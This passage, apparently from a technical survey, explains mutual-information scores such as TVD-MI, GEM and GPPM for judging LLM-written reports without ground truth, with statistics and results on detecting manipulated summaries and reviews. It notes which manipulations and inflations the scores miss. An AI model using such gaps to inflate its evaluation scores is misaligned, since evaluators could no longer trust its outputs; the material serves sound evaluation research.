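| Total variation, variational | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Only the variational estimate of total variation is unaffected, because the exaggerated ratios are still on the correct side of 1. The direct estimates are too high, so they are not lower bounds. The variational estimate of KL is still a lower bound, but it is useless because its second term averages the exaggerated ratios over shuffled pairs. Ratios between long texts can be extremely large, so a single shuffled pair can dominate the average.

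The two direct estimates of total variation are the average of ½|1 − 1/r| over matched pairs and the average of ½|r − 1| over shuffled pairs. They agree when the ratios are right, so a clear disagreement in a large sample is a sign that the ratios are wrong.

### Token probabilities

Estimating the ratio itself requires a model that assigns probabilities to text. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Since P(x, y)/[P(x)P(y)] equals P(y | x)/P(y), the ratio is the factor by which knowing the report x multiplies the probability of the peer report y.

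The Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM), which Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced, computes the logarithm of this ratio for each pair.

1. A language model rewrites both reports into a common style.
2. A second model, the evaluator, receives the report in its prompt. It then processes the peer report token by token, and the logarithms of the token probabilities add up to log p(peer report given report).
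3. The evaluator processes the peer report again without the report in the prompt, which gives log p(peer report).
4. The score for the pair is the first figure minus the second, and the average over many sources estimates the mutual information.

Suppose the prompt includes a review that criticizes a paper for not testing its method on medical images. The evaluator might then assign the word "medical" in the peer review a probability of 0.05, instead of 0.001 without that review, which adds ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats to the score. Words that the review in the prompt makes less likely lower the score, and words such as "the" hardly affect it. The total tends to grow with the length of the peer review, so models should be compared on the same set of peer reviews.

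Lu and colleagues' earlier Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) uses only log p(peer report given report) and omits log p(peer report). The omitted term does not depend on the report being scored, so the ranking of reports scored against the same peer report stays the same. But the term is needed to measure mutual information. In the 80% example, the average of log P(y | x) is −0.50 nats, and subtracting the average of log P(y), which is −0.69, gives the mutual information of 0.19. Without that subtraction, no fixed GPPM score indicates zero shared information, and every report scores low when the peer report is long or unusual.

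Errors in the evaluator's probabilities affect GEM in two opposite ways. On average,

GEM = I(X; Y) − (error with the report) + (error without it),

where each error is the KL divergence between the true distribution of peer reports and the evaluator's prediction. An evaluator that predicts poorly even with the report in the prompt gives too low a score. An evaluator that is bad at predicting peer reports on its own gives too high a score, because almost any report on any source then improves its predictions, if only by showing what a review looks like. GEM can therefore exceed the true mutual information.

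The evaluator's error without the report is the same for every model scored against the same peers, so it cancels in comparisons. Its error with the report can only lower a score, so an alteration can gain at most what that error subtracted from the honest report's score. Lu and colleagues prove such a bound for GPPM. If the error is at most ε for every report, no lie or shortcut raises the expected score by more than ε. They call this limit on the error a strong assumption, and even a small error per token adds up to many nats over a text of several hundred tokens.

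Shuffled pairs are a useful check even though GEM does not need them. With the true probabilities, the average log ratio over shuffled pairs is never above zero, and in the 80% example it is −0.22. If an evaluator's average over shuffled pairs is clearly positive, part of its score for matched pairs probably comes from format and style.

#### Access to probabilities

The evaluator has to return probabilities for text it did not write. Some commercial interfaces do not offer this, so the evaluator is usually a model with public weights. The models under evaluation can remain closed, since the method uses only their text. The evaluator can also be small. Xu and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to score reviews written by a range of language models. The rankings from its 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions had a rank correlation of 0.93.

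#### Rewriting into a common style

Token probabilities reflect everything two texts have in common, including tone, headings and favourite phrases. Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a peer review as having layers, with language style on the surface, the paper's topic below it and critical judgements at the bottom. Information about any layer helps a model predict the review, but people who evaluate reviews mostly care about the critical judgements.

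Rewriting is meant to remove the surface layer, so GPT-4o rephrased and summarised each review before Llama scored it. On a set of student peer reviews, this raised the rank correlation between the score and an instructor's grades from 0.30 to 0.43. The other layers remain after rewriting. A variant of GEM also puts a synopsis of the source in both prompts so that repeating the synopsis does not raise a report's score.

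The model that rewrites the reports should receive each one separately. If it receives both at once, it can copy a detail from one into the other and create the agreement that the score is supposed to detect. Even a careful rewrite may drop the detail that a manipulation changed, or obscure a contradiction. Robertson and Koyejo object that a separate rewriting step makes it harder to analyse formally what an adversary could do, which is one reason they prefer to ask one model a single question. It is worth comparing a sample of rewritten reports with the originals before trusting the scores.

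### Checking the peer report claim by claim

A single label for a pair of long reports leaves out a lot of detail. Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a statement-level score that keeps the yes/no critic but asks it about individual statements instead of whole reports.

1. A language model splits the peer report into separate claims.
2. For each claim, a critic judges whether the report under evaluation supports it.
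3. The same two steps are applied to peer reports about unrelated sources.
4. The score is the share of supported claims in the matched peer report minus the average share in the unrelated ones.

Suppose a faithful review of a paper supports eight of the ten claims in a peer review of the same paper, and one in ten claims in reviews of other papers. Its score is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. A review that invents a different method might fail to support three more of the ten claims, all about the method, and score 0.40. A human reader can also use the list of unsupported claims to decide where to look. Reviews tend to support general claims such as "the paper is clearly written" in both comparisons, so these claims cancel out.

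This score is also a lower bound on TVD-MI. The share of supported claims lies between 0 and 1, so it is a valid critic for total variation, and splitting the peer report into claims only processes the report, so it cannot add information. The bound is often loose. A summary that supports 60% of the claims in the matched report and none of the claims in other reports scores 0.60, even though a reader could match it to the right source every time.

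That looseness can be an advantage. Unlike TVD-MI, the statement-level score falls with every claim the report no longer supports, so it is closer to a measure of how much of the peer report's content the report covers.

The critic checks only whether the report supports the peer report's claims, not the reverse. Adding a fabricated result therefore doesn't lower a report's score unless the result contradicts one of those claims. Splitting the report into claims too, and checking them against several peer reports, would reveal such additions, but a claim that no peer report mentions may still be true.

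The older "Judgment" version of GPPM also works with claims. A language model rates how strongly the report supports each claim on an ordered scale, and the rating replaces the log ratio. When Xu and colleagues (2026) tested direct estimates with a model that only answers questions, they used a seven-point scale and converted its levels to ratios of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8. This caps each judgement's contribution at ln 8 ≈ 2.1 nats, however strong the evidence. The ratios are also a convention, since a model's top rating need not correspond to a ratio of 8. Such scores may rank reports sensibly, but their values should not be read as nats of mutual information.

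### Four design choices

Xu and colleagues (2026) describe all these methods as combinations of four choices:

- the measure, which is KL or total variation;
- the estimator, which is direct or variational;
- the unit of text, which is the token, the claim or the whole report;
- the predictor, which is either a model's token probabilities or its answers to questions.

Token probabilities can be combined only with tokens, and answers only with claims or whole reports. That leaves twelve combinations, and earlier papers had proposed three of them. The table shows the methods in this section.

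| Method | Measure and estimator | Unit and predictor | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source critic | Total variation, variational | Whole report, yes/no answers | Any language model that answers prompts; shuffled pairs | For a cheap first check for reports that misdescribe or omit much of the source |
| Statement-level score | Total variation, variational | Claims, yes/no answers | The same, plus a step that splits peer reports; many more calls | When omitted or altered details matter |
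| GEM | KL, direct | Tokens, probabilities | A model that returns probabilities for given text; a rewriting step | When such a model is available and each pair needs a graded score |
| GPPM with tokens | KL, direct, without the baseline term | Tokens, probabilities | The same as GEM, with one pass fewer | When several reports compete against the same peer report |
| GPPM with judgements | KL, direct | Claims, graded answers | Any language model that answers prompts; a scale of support | When only a ranking matters and yes/no answers are too coarse |

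The choices of predictor, unit of text, measure and estimator depend on each other. A yes/no answer is enough for the variational form of total variation but not for KL, and token probabilities supply the log ratio needed to estimate KL directly. These two pairings did best overall among the mutual information scores compared by Xu and colleagues (2026). A sensible order is to choose the predictor first, since it depends on which models are available, then the unit of text, based on the kind of manipulation that matters, and then a measure and estimator that suit both.

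The methods need very different amounts of computation. With one matched and four unrelated peer reports, as Xu and colleagues used, the same-source critic needs five queries per report. If each peer report contains ten claims, the statement-level score needs fifty queries, plus the calls that split the peer reports into claims. GEM needs two passes through the evaluator and a rewrite of both reports.

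The choice of unrelated sources also matters, because it defines the product distribution and therefore the quantity being estimated. If the pool mixes papers on biology, economics and machine learning, a critic can recognise most matched pairs by topic, and a review that gets the topic right but the method wrong will score well. Drawing the shuffled pairs from papers on the same topic makes the critic rely on finer details. Xu and colleagues did this for some of their datasets by sampling unrelated peer reports from the same class or subject category. Scores will usually be lower with a narrow pool, so a threshold set on a broad pool does not carry over.

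## How many samples are needed and what they can certify

An evaluator sees only a sample of report pairs, so estimates have sampling error even after the critic, prompt and pool of unrelated sources are chosen. For a fixed critic, this error is easy to calculate, and a few hundred pairs are often enough. Guaranteeing a lower bound on ordinary mutual information is much harder, and for long texts no realistic sample is large enough.

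### The margin of error of a fixed critic

The critic's score, TPR + TNR − 1, adds two proportions. With m matched and n shuffled pairs, its standard error is

√( TPR(1 − TPR)/m + TNR(1 − TNR)/n ).

In the earlier example with 200 pairs of each kind, the first model had a TPR and a TNR of 0.85, so the standard error of its score is 0.036. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, which makes the score 0.70 ± 0.07. The second model, with a TPR of 0.60, scores 0.45 ± 0.08. The gap of 0.25 has a margin of ±0.11 if the two samples are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

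The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. Halving it from ±0.07 takes 800 pairs of each kind, and reducing it to ±0.01 takes nearly 10,000. Someone who can't predict the critic's accuracy can plan for the worst case, in which both rates are 0.5 and 200 pairs of each kind give a margin of ±0.10.

Rare manipulation is hard to detect at these sample sizes. In the yes/no example, reversing 2% of the answers lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.288. Reducing the margin on the difference between two models' scores to 0.012, the size of that drop, takes about 22,000 matched and 22,000 shuffled pairs for each model. If the evaluator has both the honest and the altered answers to the same questions, about 1,100 pairs of each kind are enough, because 98% of the answers are identical and cancel out. A researcher who makes the alterations in an experiment has both sets,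 but an auditor doesn't have the honest answers.

The same formula also gives a lower bound. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the score and proves that, in large samples, the result exceeds the true total variation distance at most 5% of the time. For the first model, this certifies a TVD-MI of at least 0.64. This large-sample approximation is unreliable when the critic makes almost no mistakes. If the critic labels all 400 pairs correctly, the standard error is 0 and the formula gives a lower bound of 1, the maximum possible. Exact binomial limits still allow an error rate of 1.8% on each kind of pair, so the sample certifies only about 0.96.

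More pairs do not make the critic more accurate. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that the score falls below the true TVD-MI by twice the difference between the critic's error rate and the lowest possible error rate. A score of 0.70 corresponds to an error rate of 15%. If the lowest possible error rate is 1%, the true TVD-MI is 0.98, but the weaker critic will still give 0.70 even with a million pairs.

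A critic that returns a graded answer also needs a cutoff, and the obvious choice can miss a real difference. Michel and Näf compare two samples of 10,000 points whose distributions differ in only 1% of cases. With the usual cutoff of 50%, their classifier scores −0.003 with a standard error of 0.007, so it detects nothing. With a cutoff of 70%, it scores 0.006 with a standard error of 0.0009, which is clear evidence of a difference. The stricter cutoff ignores the many uninformative points, which would only add noise. Counting only "Significant" as "same" could help in the same way when most reports are too vague to match. An evaluator who tries every cutoff on the same data needs a bound that accounts for the search, and Michel and Näf provide one.

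### Pairs that share a source

The formula assumes independent pairs. Pairs about the same paper are not independent, because if its topic is unusual, all of them are easy to match. The usual correction multiplies the variance by the *design effect*. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives this as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of pairs per source and ρ is the correlation between results on the same source.

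Suppose the 200 matched pairs come from 40 papers, with five pairs each and ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 200 pairs are equivalent to about 67 independent ones. If the same holds for the shuffled pairs, the margin grows from ±0.07 to ±0.12. With ρ = 1, the sample would be equivalent to only 40 independent pairs, however many pairs came from each paper.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this correlation from the data. *GYROval* relays the advice to have at least about 50 clusters, since the method understates the error when there are few. Shuffled pairs are harder to cluster because each one involves two sources. A simple alternative is to resample whole sources, as Robertson and Koyejo do for their detection results. They make 87,000 comparisons on the ICLR reviews, 870 per source, but these come from only 100 papers.

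### Why mutual information is harder to certify

A single yes/no answer can change the critic's score only slightly, so a sample of ordinary pairs gives a good estimate of the average. Mutual information, however, can depend heavily on events too rare to appear in the sample. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider methods that use N samples to compute a lower bound on mutual information that holds with 99% confidence for any distribution. They show that with 50 or more samples, any such method returns at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96. This limit is 14.2 nats for 100 samples and 28 for 100,000, even if the true value is in the hundreds.

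One of their arguments can be illustrated with 200 shuffled pairs, none of which looks like a matched pair. Shuffled pairs might still look matched one time in 200, because 200 samples will miss an event that rare 37% of the time. If one shuffled pair in 200 comes from the matched distribution, no pair can be more than 200 times as likely under the matched distribution as under the shuffled one, so the KL divergence is at most ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats. A method guaranteed to be right for every distribution has to allow for this possibility.

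McAllester and Stratos find this argument awkward for mutual information because it assumes full knowledge of the matched distribution, which also determines the shuffled one. Their main proof uses *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable a variable is. Two reports cannot share more information than either one contains, so a certificate of high mutual information also certifies that each report is hard to predict on its own. Such a certificate would have to rule out every better predictor, including models nobody has built, and McAllester and Stratos compare it to a proof that superintelligence does not exist.

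The result contradicted a published claim that MINE, a neural-network estimator of mutual information, needs only polynomially many samples. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof of that claim.

### The ceiling for other f-divergences

Robertson and Koyejo extend the entropy argument to f-mutual information. Their Theorem 3.3 concerns estimators that use only how often each pair of reports occurs, not the reports' content. The proof replaces the true distribution with a simpler one that the sample cannot rule out.

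1. List all possible pairs of reports from the most to the least likely, and choose a whole number k. A larger k makes the result more certain but weaker.
2. Leave the first kN² pairs unchanged. Spread the remaining probability evenly over the next kN² pairs and drop all the others. The new distribution has at most M = 2kN² possible pairs.
3. Every pair beyond the first kN² has a probability of at most 1/(kN²) under either distribution. A sample of N contains N(N − 1)/2 ways for two draws to coincide, so the chance that any of these rare pairs appears twice is at most 1/(2k) for each distribution.
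4. If no rare pair repeats, both distributions produce the same counts. An estimator that is safe for the simpler distribution must then give an equally low answer for the true one.

The certified value is therefore at most the highest f-mutual information possible with M pairs, except with probability δ + 1/k, where δ is the estimator's own permitted failure rate. The highest value occurs when there are M equally likely pairs and each report determines the other. A real combination then has probability 1/M, while independence would give it 1/M², so the ratio inside f is M. The ratio is 0 for every other combination, which gives the ceiling

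(1/M) · f(M) + (1 − 1/M) · f(0).

For KL divergence this equals ln M, and for total variation it equals 1 − 1/M. The table uses k = 20.

| Samples N | M = 40N² | KL ceiling (nats) | Total variation ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 8.3 | 0.99975 |
| 100 | 400,000 | 12.9 | 0.9999975 |
| 3,500 | 490 million | 20.0 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 517,000 | 1.07 × 10¹³ | 30.0 | 1 − 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Each additional nat multiplies the required sample size by about 1.65. Robertson and Koyejo conclude that total variation can certify large scores with few samples, while KL may need exponentially more, and they use this to motivate TVD-MI. The formula supports their arithmetic but gives little reason to prefer TVD-MI in practice.

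#### What the ceiling leaves open

A ceiling only rules out higher values, and it may be far above anything an estimator can reach. With k = 20 and two samples, the total variation ceiling is 0.994, but a critic that correctly labels two matched and two shuffled pairs certifies nothing. The gap is wider for free text. Whether reports are related cannot be determined from counts of unique reports, so a method that uses only these counts cannot rule out independence and cannot certify any value above 0, for any choice of f.

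The same-source critic can certify 0.64 because it reads the text of the reports. Robertson and Koyejo formally describe the critic as a rule applied to the counts, which omit that text. Their theorem therefore does not explain why the critic works, and they derive its accuracy from the separate square-root rule.

The total variation ceiling is also high partly because total variation levels off near its maximum. If reports identify their source perfectly, going from 400,000 to 4 million equally likely sources raises mutual information by 2.3 nats but TVD-MI by only about 0.000002. KL needs more samples for each extra nat because it continues to measure differences that barely change total variation. Whether a score can distinguish a faithful report from a manipulated one depends instead on the gap between their scores and the noise in each.

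Pearson's *chi-squared* divergence is a good test of the claim that bounded measures are the safe ones. It uses f(t) = (t − 1)², so f(M) = (M − 1)² and f(0) = 1, and the ceiling is

(M − 1)²/M + (M − 1)/M = M − 1.

With 100 samples, the ceiling on chi-squared is 399,999, and it grows with the square of the sample size. KL is also unbounded, but its ceiling grows only logarithmically, so whether a measure is bounded doesn't determine how fast its ceiling rises. For all three measures, the sample size limits M, the number of distinguishable pairs. The ceiling is ln M for KL, 1 − 1/M for total variation and M − 1 for chi-squared.

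Chi-squared has a higher ceiling than total variation, but it can be harder to estimate. For example, if one kind of pair makes up one in ten matched pairs but only one in 10,000 shuffled pairs, its ratio is 1,000, and it contributes about 0.05 to TVD-MI, 0.69 nats to mutual information and 100 to chi-squared. A sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs has a 90% chance of containing no pairs of this kind. Missing them causes a tolerable error in the total variation estimate but a very large one in the chi-squared estimate.

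The formula also fails for functions that grow faster than t². With f(t) = t³ − 1 and two possible pairs, it gives a maximum of 3, but probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 produce 10.1, and more unequal probabilities give arbitrarily large values. The lemma behind the theorem relies on the false assumption that equal probabilities always give the maximum. KL and total variation are unaffected.

The better and simpler statistical argument for total variation is that a yes/no critic's answers have a fixed range, so its margin of error is known in advance, whatever the reports contain.

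#### Estimates without a certificate

An estimate can be accurate even if nobody can guarantee its accuracy. Like GEM, the estimate that McAllester and Stratos recommend is the average loss of a model that predicts a text without using the text paired with it, minus the average loss of one that does use that paired text. Both estimates can be too high or too low.

McAllester and Stratos tested this on artificial data with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, training every estimator on batches of 128 samples. The difference of losses gave 104.2 nats, while the estimators based on lower bounds gave between 4.9 and 62. They tuned each estimator's settings against the true value, which favours all of the estimators. On real text, the method gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. Shuffled pairs gave slightly below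 0, as expected.

With k = 20, the KL ceiling reaches 55 bits only at about 27 million samples, and 120 bits at about 2 × 10¹⁷. Anyone who reports values this high for long texts is trusting the predictive models.

The average also has sampling error, which depends on how much the scores vary between pairs. If GEM scores have a standard deviation of 30 nats, 200 independent pairs give a margin of ±4.2 nats. This margin does not include errors in the evaluator's probabilities.

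### Scoring many models with fewer comparisons

If every model is compared with every other, the number of critic calls grows roughly with the square of the number of models. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs for k models, and each pair needs at least 2n critic calls for n sources, half on matched reports and half on shuffled ones (Robertson, *From TVD Mutual Information to Item Response Theory*, blog post, 2025). With 200 sources, thirty models require at least 174,000 calls and sixty require at least 708,000. Robertson and Koyejo report 4.35 million calls and 72 hours of computation for their whole study.

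Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, proposes computing only some of the scores and predicting the rest. The idea comes from *item response theory*, which models exam results in terms of each student's ability and each question's difficulty. Here the score of model i on source j is approximately

s_ij = θ_i − b_j,

where θ_i describes how well the model's reports match those of its peers, and b_j describes how hard reports on that source are to match. If one model scores 0.2 higher than another on one source, it should do so on every source. A model that manipulates only one topic breaks this assumption, so predicted scores could hide exactly the case an auditor is looking for.

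Robertson tests the additivity assumption on two models and two sources at a time, checking whether the gap between the models is the same on both sources. The two gaps differed by a median of 0.13 for PubMed summaries, 0.15 for literary translations and 0.08 for ICLR reviews. In the worst 5% of cases they differed by about 0.5 or more, which is large for scores with a standard deviation of 0.31. Additivity therefore describes typical scores better than individual ones. Robertson advises measuring this discrepancy on a small complete subset first, and going ahead only if the median is below 0.2.

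Using the logistic transformation common in item response theory hardly matters here. When Robertson predicted held-out scores, the typical error was 0.121 without it and 0.123 with it. The paper argues against it because it makes the discrepancies several times larger, but the transformation stretches every difference between scores at least twofold, so the discrepancies with and without it are not on the same scale.

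The experiment on using fewer scores covered 30 sets of instructions and 200 PubMed articles. Robertson set aside a fifth of the scores for testing, then fitted the model once to the remaining scores and once to a third of the full set. The rankings from the two fits had a correlation of 0.972, and the typical prediction error rose only from 0.111 to 0.117 with the smaller set. Every model needed scores on at least three sources, and every source needed scores from at least three models. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3 as the critic changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.872 between the two critics on 100 of the articles.

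Reproducing the full ranking is useful only if that ranking is good. Robertson checked whether average scores separated faithful reports from manipulated or low-effort ones. With a third of the scores, the AUC was 0.967 on PubMed and 0.938 on translations, but only 0.646 on the ICLR reviews, even though their correlation with the full ranking was 0.950. Robertson attributes the low ICLR figure to the reviews being hard to tell apart, which a complete set of comparisons would not fix. The PubMed AUC is computed from 4 faithful and 15 problematic sets of instructions, which form 60 possible pairs, so its drop from 0.983 with the larger set is a difference of one pair.

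Computing only a third of the scores may save less than two-thirds of the work, because each score is an average over comparisons with all 29 other models. If one comparison counts towards both models' scores, a random third of the scores still requires about 55% of the comparisons. The computation also grows with at least the square of the number of models, unless the evaluator also samples which peers to compare each model with.

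It is also unclear what the scores measure. In Robertson's paper, the critic judges whether two responses come from the same *agent*, but in the blog post and the work with Koyejo, it judges whether they come from the same *source*. A same-agent critic would reward a recognisable writing style, which has little to do with preserving information. The paper reuses the responses and critic judgements from the work with Koyejo, so the most likely explanation is a mistake in its description. Its appendix also lists models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although the original responses came from GPT-4o-mini under different instructions. Anyone reusing the method should first check the prompt in the released data.

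## Tests on reports known to be faithful or manipulated

To test whether a score detects manipulation, researchers use reports they already know to be faithful or manipulated. They instruct a model to write some reports honestly and others dishonestly, or they damage existing reports. Two large studies tested the scores described above this way. In the first, TVD-MI separated good reports from bad ones better than an LLM judge on most datasets. The second found that TVD-MI fails to detect many ways of making a report worse.

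### Ten datasets and thirty instructions

The ICLR reviews were one of ten datasets in Robertson and Koyejo's study. Two others contain German texts to translate into English, and seven contain texts to summarise, from chat dialogues and Reddit posts to medical articles and legislation. Robertson and Koyejo gave GPT-4o-mini about thirty instructions for each dataset. *Good-faith* instructions call for accurate work, sometimes in an unusual style such as poetry or bureaucratic prose. *Problematic* instructions call for distortion or minimal effort. For a news story, examples include changing numbers and places, hinting at a hidden agenda, and writing three bullet points of at most five words each.

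GPT-4o-mini was also the same-source critic and the LLM judge. Using one model in every role means that differences between reports come from the instructions, not from ability. But the critic mostly compared texts written in its own style, so the results may not hold for reports from several different models.

The groups are based on the instructions, and some assignments are debatable. A translation that adds statistics wherever possible counts as faithful, while one in words a child could understand counts as low effort. An excessively enthusiastic review that glosses over a paper's limitations counts as good faith. Such cases could shift the results in either direction.

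Robertson and Koyejo preregistered their hypotheses, including that every score would separate the two groups with a Cohen's d above 0.5. They later expanded the study from three datasets to ten, merged four categories of behaviour into two, and added the AUC analysis. The preregistration therefore supports the effect sizes more strongly than the AUCs.

### Effect sizes and AUCs

| Dataset | TVD-MI, d | Judge with source, d | Judge without source, d | TVD-MI, AUC for pairs |
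|---|---|---|---|---|
| News translation (WMT14) | 3.32 | 2.53 | 0.24 | 0.710 |
| Literary translation (Opus Books) | 3.08 | 3.50 | −0.62 | 0.703 |
| Dialogues (SAMSum) | 6.14 | 2.70 | 0.54 | 0.754 |
| Medical articles (PubMed) | 6.53 | 8.14 | 3.25 | 0.753 |
| News from several sources (Multi-News) | 6.55 | 4.06 | 0.54 | 0.755 |
| Legislation (BillSum) | 5.91 | 4.23 | 0.16 | 0.732 |
| News (CNN/Daily Mail) | 5.87 | 3.55 | 0.72 | 0.762 |
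| Reddit posts (Reddit TIFU) | 7.23 | 2.70 | 0.05 | 0.772 |
| News in one sentence (XSum) | 6.69 | 3.39 | −0.28 | 0.767 |
| Peer reviews (ICLR 2023) | 1.82 | 0.26 | −1.69 | 0.544 |

Robertson and Koyejo give the mean d for TVD-MI as 5.20, although the ten values in their table average 5.31. The judge with access to the source averages 3.5 and beats TVD-MI on PubMed and literary translation. Without the source, the judge averages 0.3 and scores the problematic reports higher than the faithful ones on three datasets. Robertson and Koyejo count six successes out of ten for the judge without the source, but two of the six are large effects in the wrong direction.

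Not every information score shares TVD-MI's advantage over the judge. With Llama 3.3 70B, the two scores built from token probabilities average about 2.0 for an estimate similar to GEM and 2.4 for GPPM, both below the judge with the source.

The study also reports that detection works best when the source is about ten times as long as the report, and less well when the ratio is much higher or lower. For TVD-MI, a curve with a peak explains 67% of the variation between datasets, while a straight line explains 5%. But the low ratios all come from translation and the highest from peer review. Across the seven summarisation datasets, whose ratios range from 4.8 to 18.5, d shows no clear trend, so the peak probably reflects the type of task.

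#### How a d of 7 fits with an AUC of 0.77

The d of 7 and the AUC of 0.77 both come from the Reddit summaries, but they measure different things. If scores were normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, a d of 7 would give an AUC of practically 1, and an AUC of 0.77 would correspond to a d of about 1.05.

Robertson and Koyejo calculate the AUC separately for each source, then average over sources. For each source, they compare every pair of faithful reports with every mixed pair, which has one faithful and one problematic report. The AUC is the proportion of these comparisons in which the faithful pair scores higher, with ties counted as half. Many pairs tie because each score comes from the critic's answers about two texts, in both orders, and so takes only a few values. If the critic gave each pair a single yes/no label, an AUC of 0.77 would require it to label faithful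 pairs "same" 54 percentage points more often than mixed pairs, for example 90% of the time against 36%.

Cohen's d compares group averages. Each report's score is an average over comparisons with all the other reports on the same source, and each group contains a dozen or more kinds of report. The calculation also pairs scores by source, which removes the differences between easy and hard sources. Averaging reduces the noise but leaves the gap between the groups unchanged. For example, if the gap equals one standard deviation of a single comparison and each group's average contains 100 independent comparisons, the noise in the difference between the two averages is only 0.14 standard deviations, about a seventh of the gap.

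In Robertson's later analysis of the same data, the pair-level AUC on PubMed is 0.753, but it rises to 0.983 when each kind of report gets one average score over all articles. TVD-MI is thus much better at recognising a model that manipulates everything it writes than at recognising a single manipulated report.

### The weak result on peer reviews

The AUC of 0.544 on the ICLR reviews is barely better than guessing, and the two scores from token probabilities did worse, at 0.484 and 0.417. Robertson and Koyejo suggest that a review leaves out so much of the paper that little remains to compare. But XSum summaries are almost as short relative to their sources, and the AUC on them is 0.767.

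The choice of faithful reviews probably contributed. One of the study's four faithful kinds for this dataset is the human referees' reviews, which share less information with the model-written ones. Three of the six faithful pairs on each paper therefore include a human review, compared with a quarter of the mixed pairs. This lowers the faithful pairs' scores. Some of the problematic instructions also don't require factual errors. A reviewer who is condescending or obsessed with benchmarks can still describe the paper accurately, so a measure of shared information should give that review a high score.

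The averages for five kinds of review show which manipulations TVD-MI catches on this dataset.

| Kind of review | TVD-MI | Judge with paper | Judge without paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.901 | 0.698 | 0.909 |
| Written from very brief notes | 0.894 | 0.539 | 0.777 |
| Altered results | 0.893 | 0.565 | 0.750 |
| Written by human referees | 0.818 | 0.436 | 0.383 |
| Different method (Method Shift) | 0.758 | 0.615 | 0.913 |

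TVD-MI scores reviews with a different method 0.143 lower than faithful ones, but reviews with altered results only 0.008 lower. The judge does better on altered results, rating those reviews well below the faithful ones even without the paper. Some alterations may also be missing from the finished reviews, because the model first wrote notes with false results and then a review that may have mentioned few of them.

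Given these averages, no threshold would work well. A cut-off high enough to catch altered results would also flag nearly every human review. A cut-off of 0.79 would separate the average Method Shift review from the average human one, but each average is only 0.03 away from it. Human reviews score lowest or close to lowest in all three columns, so scoring a mix of human and model-written reports requires a separate baseline for each.

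Changed facts are much easier to detect in short texts. On CNN/Daily Mail, TVD-MI gives faithful summaries 0.702 and summaries with altered facts 0.371. A summary of a few sentences contains little besides the facts that the manipulation changes. Summaries that hint at a conspiracy score 0.623, close to the 0.636 for human-written ones. They mostly add claims and keep the true ones, so the critic still has plenty to match. The judge that sees the article also detects altered facts more easily than conspiracy hints. It gives summaries with altered facts 0.324, those with conspiracy hints 0.703, and faithful ones 0.876.

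### Surface changes

On the Reddit summaries, Robertson and Koyejo also tested four mechanical changes: switching the case of every fifth character, imposing a standard format, adding constant padding and inserting repeated markers. TVD-MI's AUC fell from 0.772 to between 0.707 and 0.759, with case switching lowering it the most. The AUC of the estimate similar to GEM fell further, from 0.689 to as low as 0.553 with the inserted markers.

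The judge with the source scored between 0.536 and 0.667 under the same changes. An earlier version of the paper reported scores between 0.505 and 0.537 and described them as random performance. The latest version converts the judge's preferences into a pair score by averaging how often each report in the pair beats the others on that source. A judge ranks individual reports, so any test on pairs needs a conversion like this, which may explain part of the judge's apparent weakness.

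All four changes raised the average TVD-MI estimate, by up to 0.113 for the inserted markers, although none adds information about the post. Markers that appear in every report should make shuffled pairs look alike too, so subtracting the baseline should cancel the effect. But the 870 critic calls that Robertson and Koyejo count per source cover only pairs of reports on that source, leaving none for shuffled pairs. Anyone who reuses the published scores should check how the released code calculates the baseline.

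None of the four was an *adaptive attack*, in which someone repeatedly changes a report, checks the new score and keeps the changes that work. The four show that TVD-MI tolerates some crude disturbances, but they are little evidence of how well it would work against a model that searches for its weaknesses.

### The comparison of August 2026

Xu and colleagues (2026) compared TVD-MI with competing methods under the same rules. They used seven datasets: ICLR 2026 reviews, two sets of student peer reviews, two sets of summaries, and two sets of answers to questions, one of them medical. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was the critic for TVD-MI and for the statement-level score. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters supplied the probabilities for GEM. Four models were used as judges, and each was given a reference text alongside the report.

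There were six kinds of degradation:

- replacing the report with one about another source;
- deleting every other sentence;
- deleting every other sentence and having a model fill the gaps from what remains;
- rewriting the report from weak context only, such as a paper's abstract;
- compressing it to about a tenth of its length;
- reversing its verdict while keeping its structure and vocabulary.

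The six kinds of score inflation were rephrasing the report, appending meaningless filler, and shifting its opinions in a positive, negative, hedged or extreme direction. Some changes don't apply to some datasets, which leaves 37 degradation tests and 30 inflation tests. A score passes a degradation test if its average falls significantly at the 5% level, and an inflation test if its average does not rise significantly.

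For five of the seven datasets, the comparison text was a reference that the researchers treated as correct. For the other two, the ICLR reviews and one of the student collections, it was a peer report. Most of the evidence therefore comes from an easier setting than one where nobody has a correct answer.

Four datasets have human ratings of each report. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with those ratings, followed by the number of failed tests on all seven datasets.

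| Score | Student reviews, reference | Student reviews, peer | News summaries | Medical answers | Degradations missed (of 37) | Inflations failed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 0.286 | 0.042 | 0.140 | 0.110 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level score | 0.201 | 0.468 | 0.208 | 0.228 | 3 | 0 |
| GEM | 0.460 | 0.475 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 5 | 7 |
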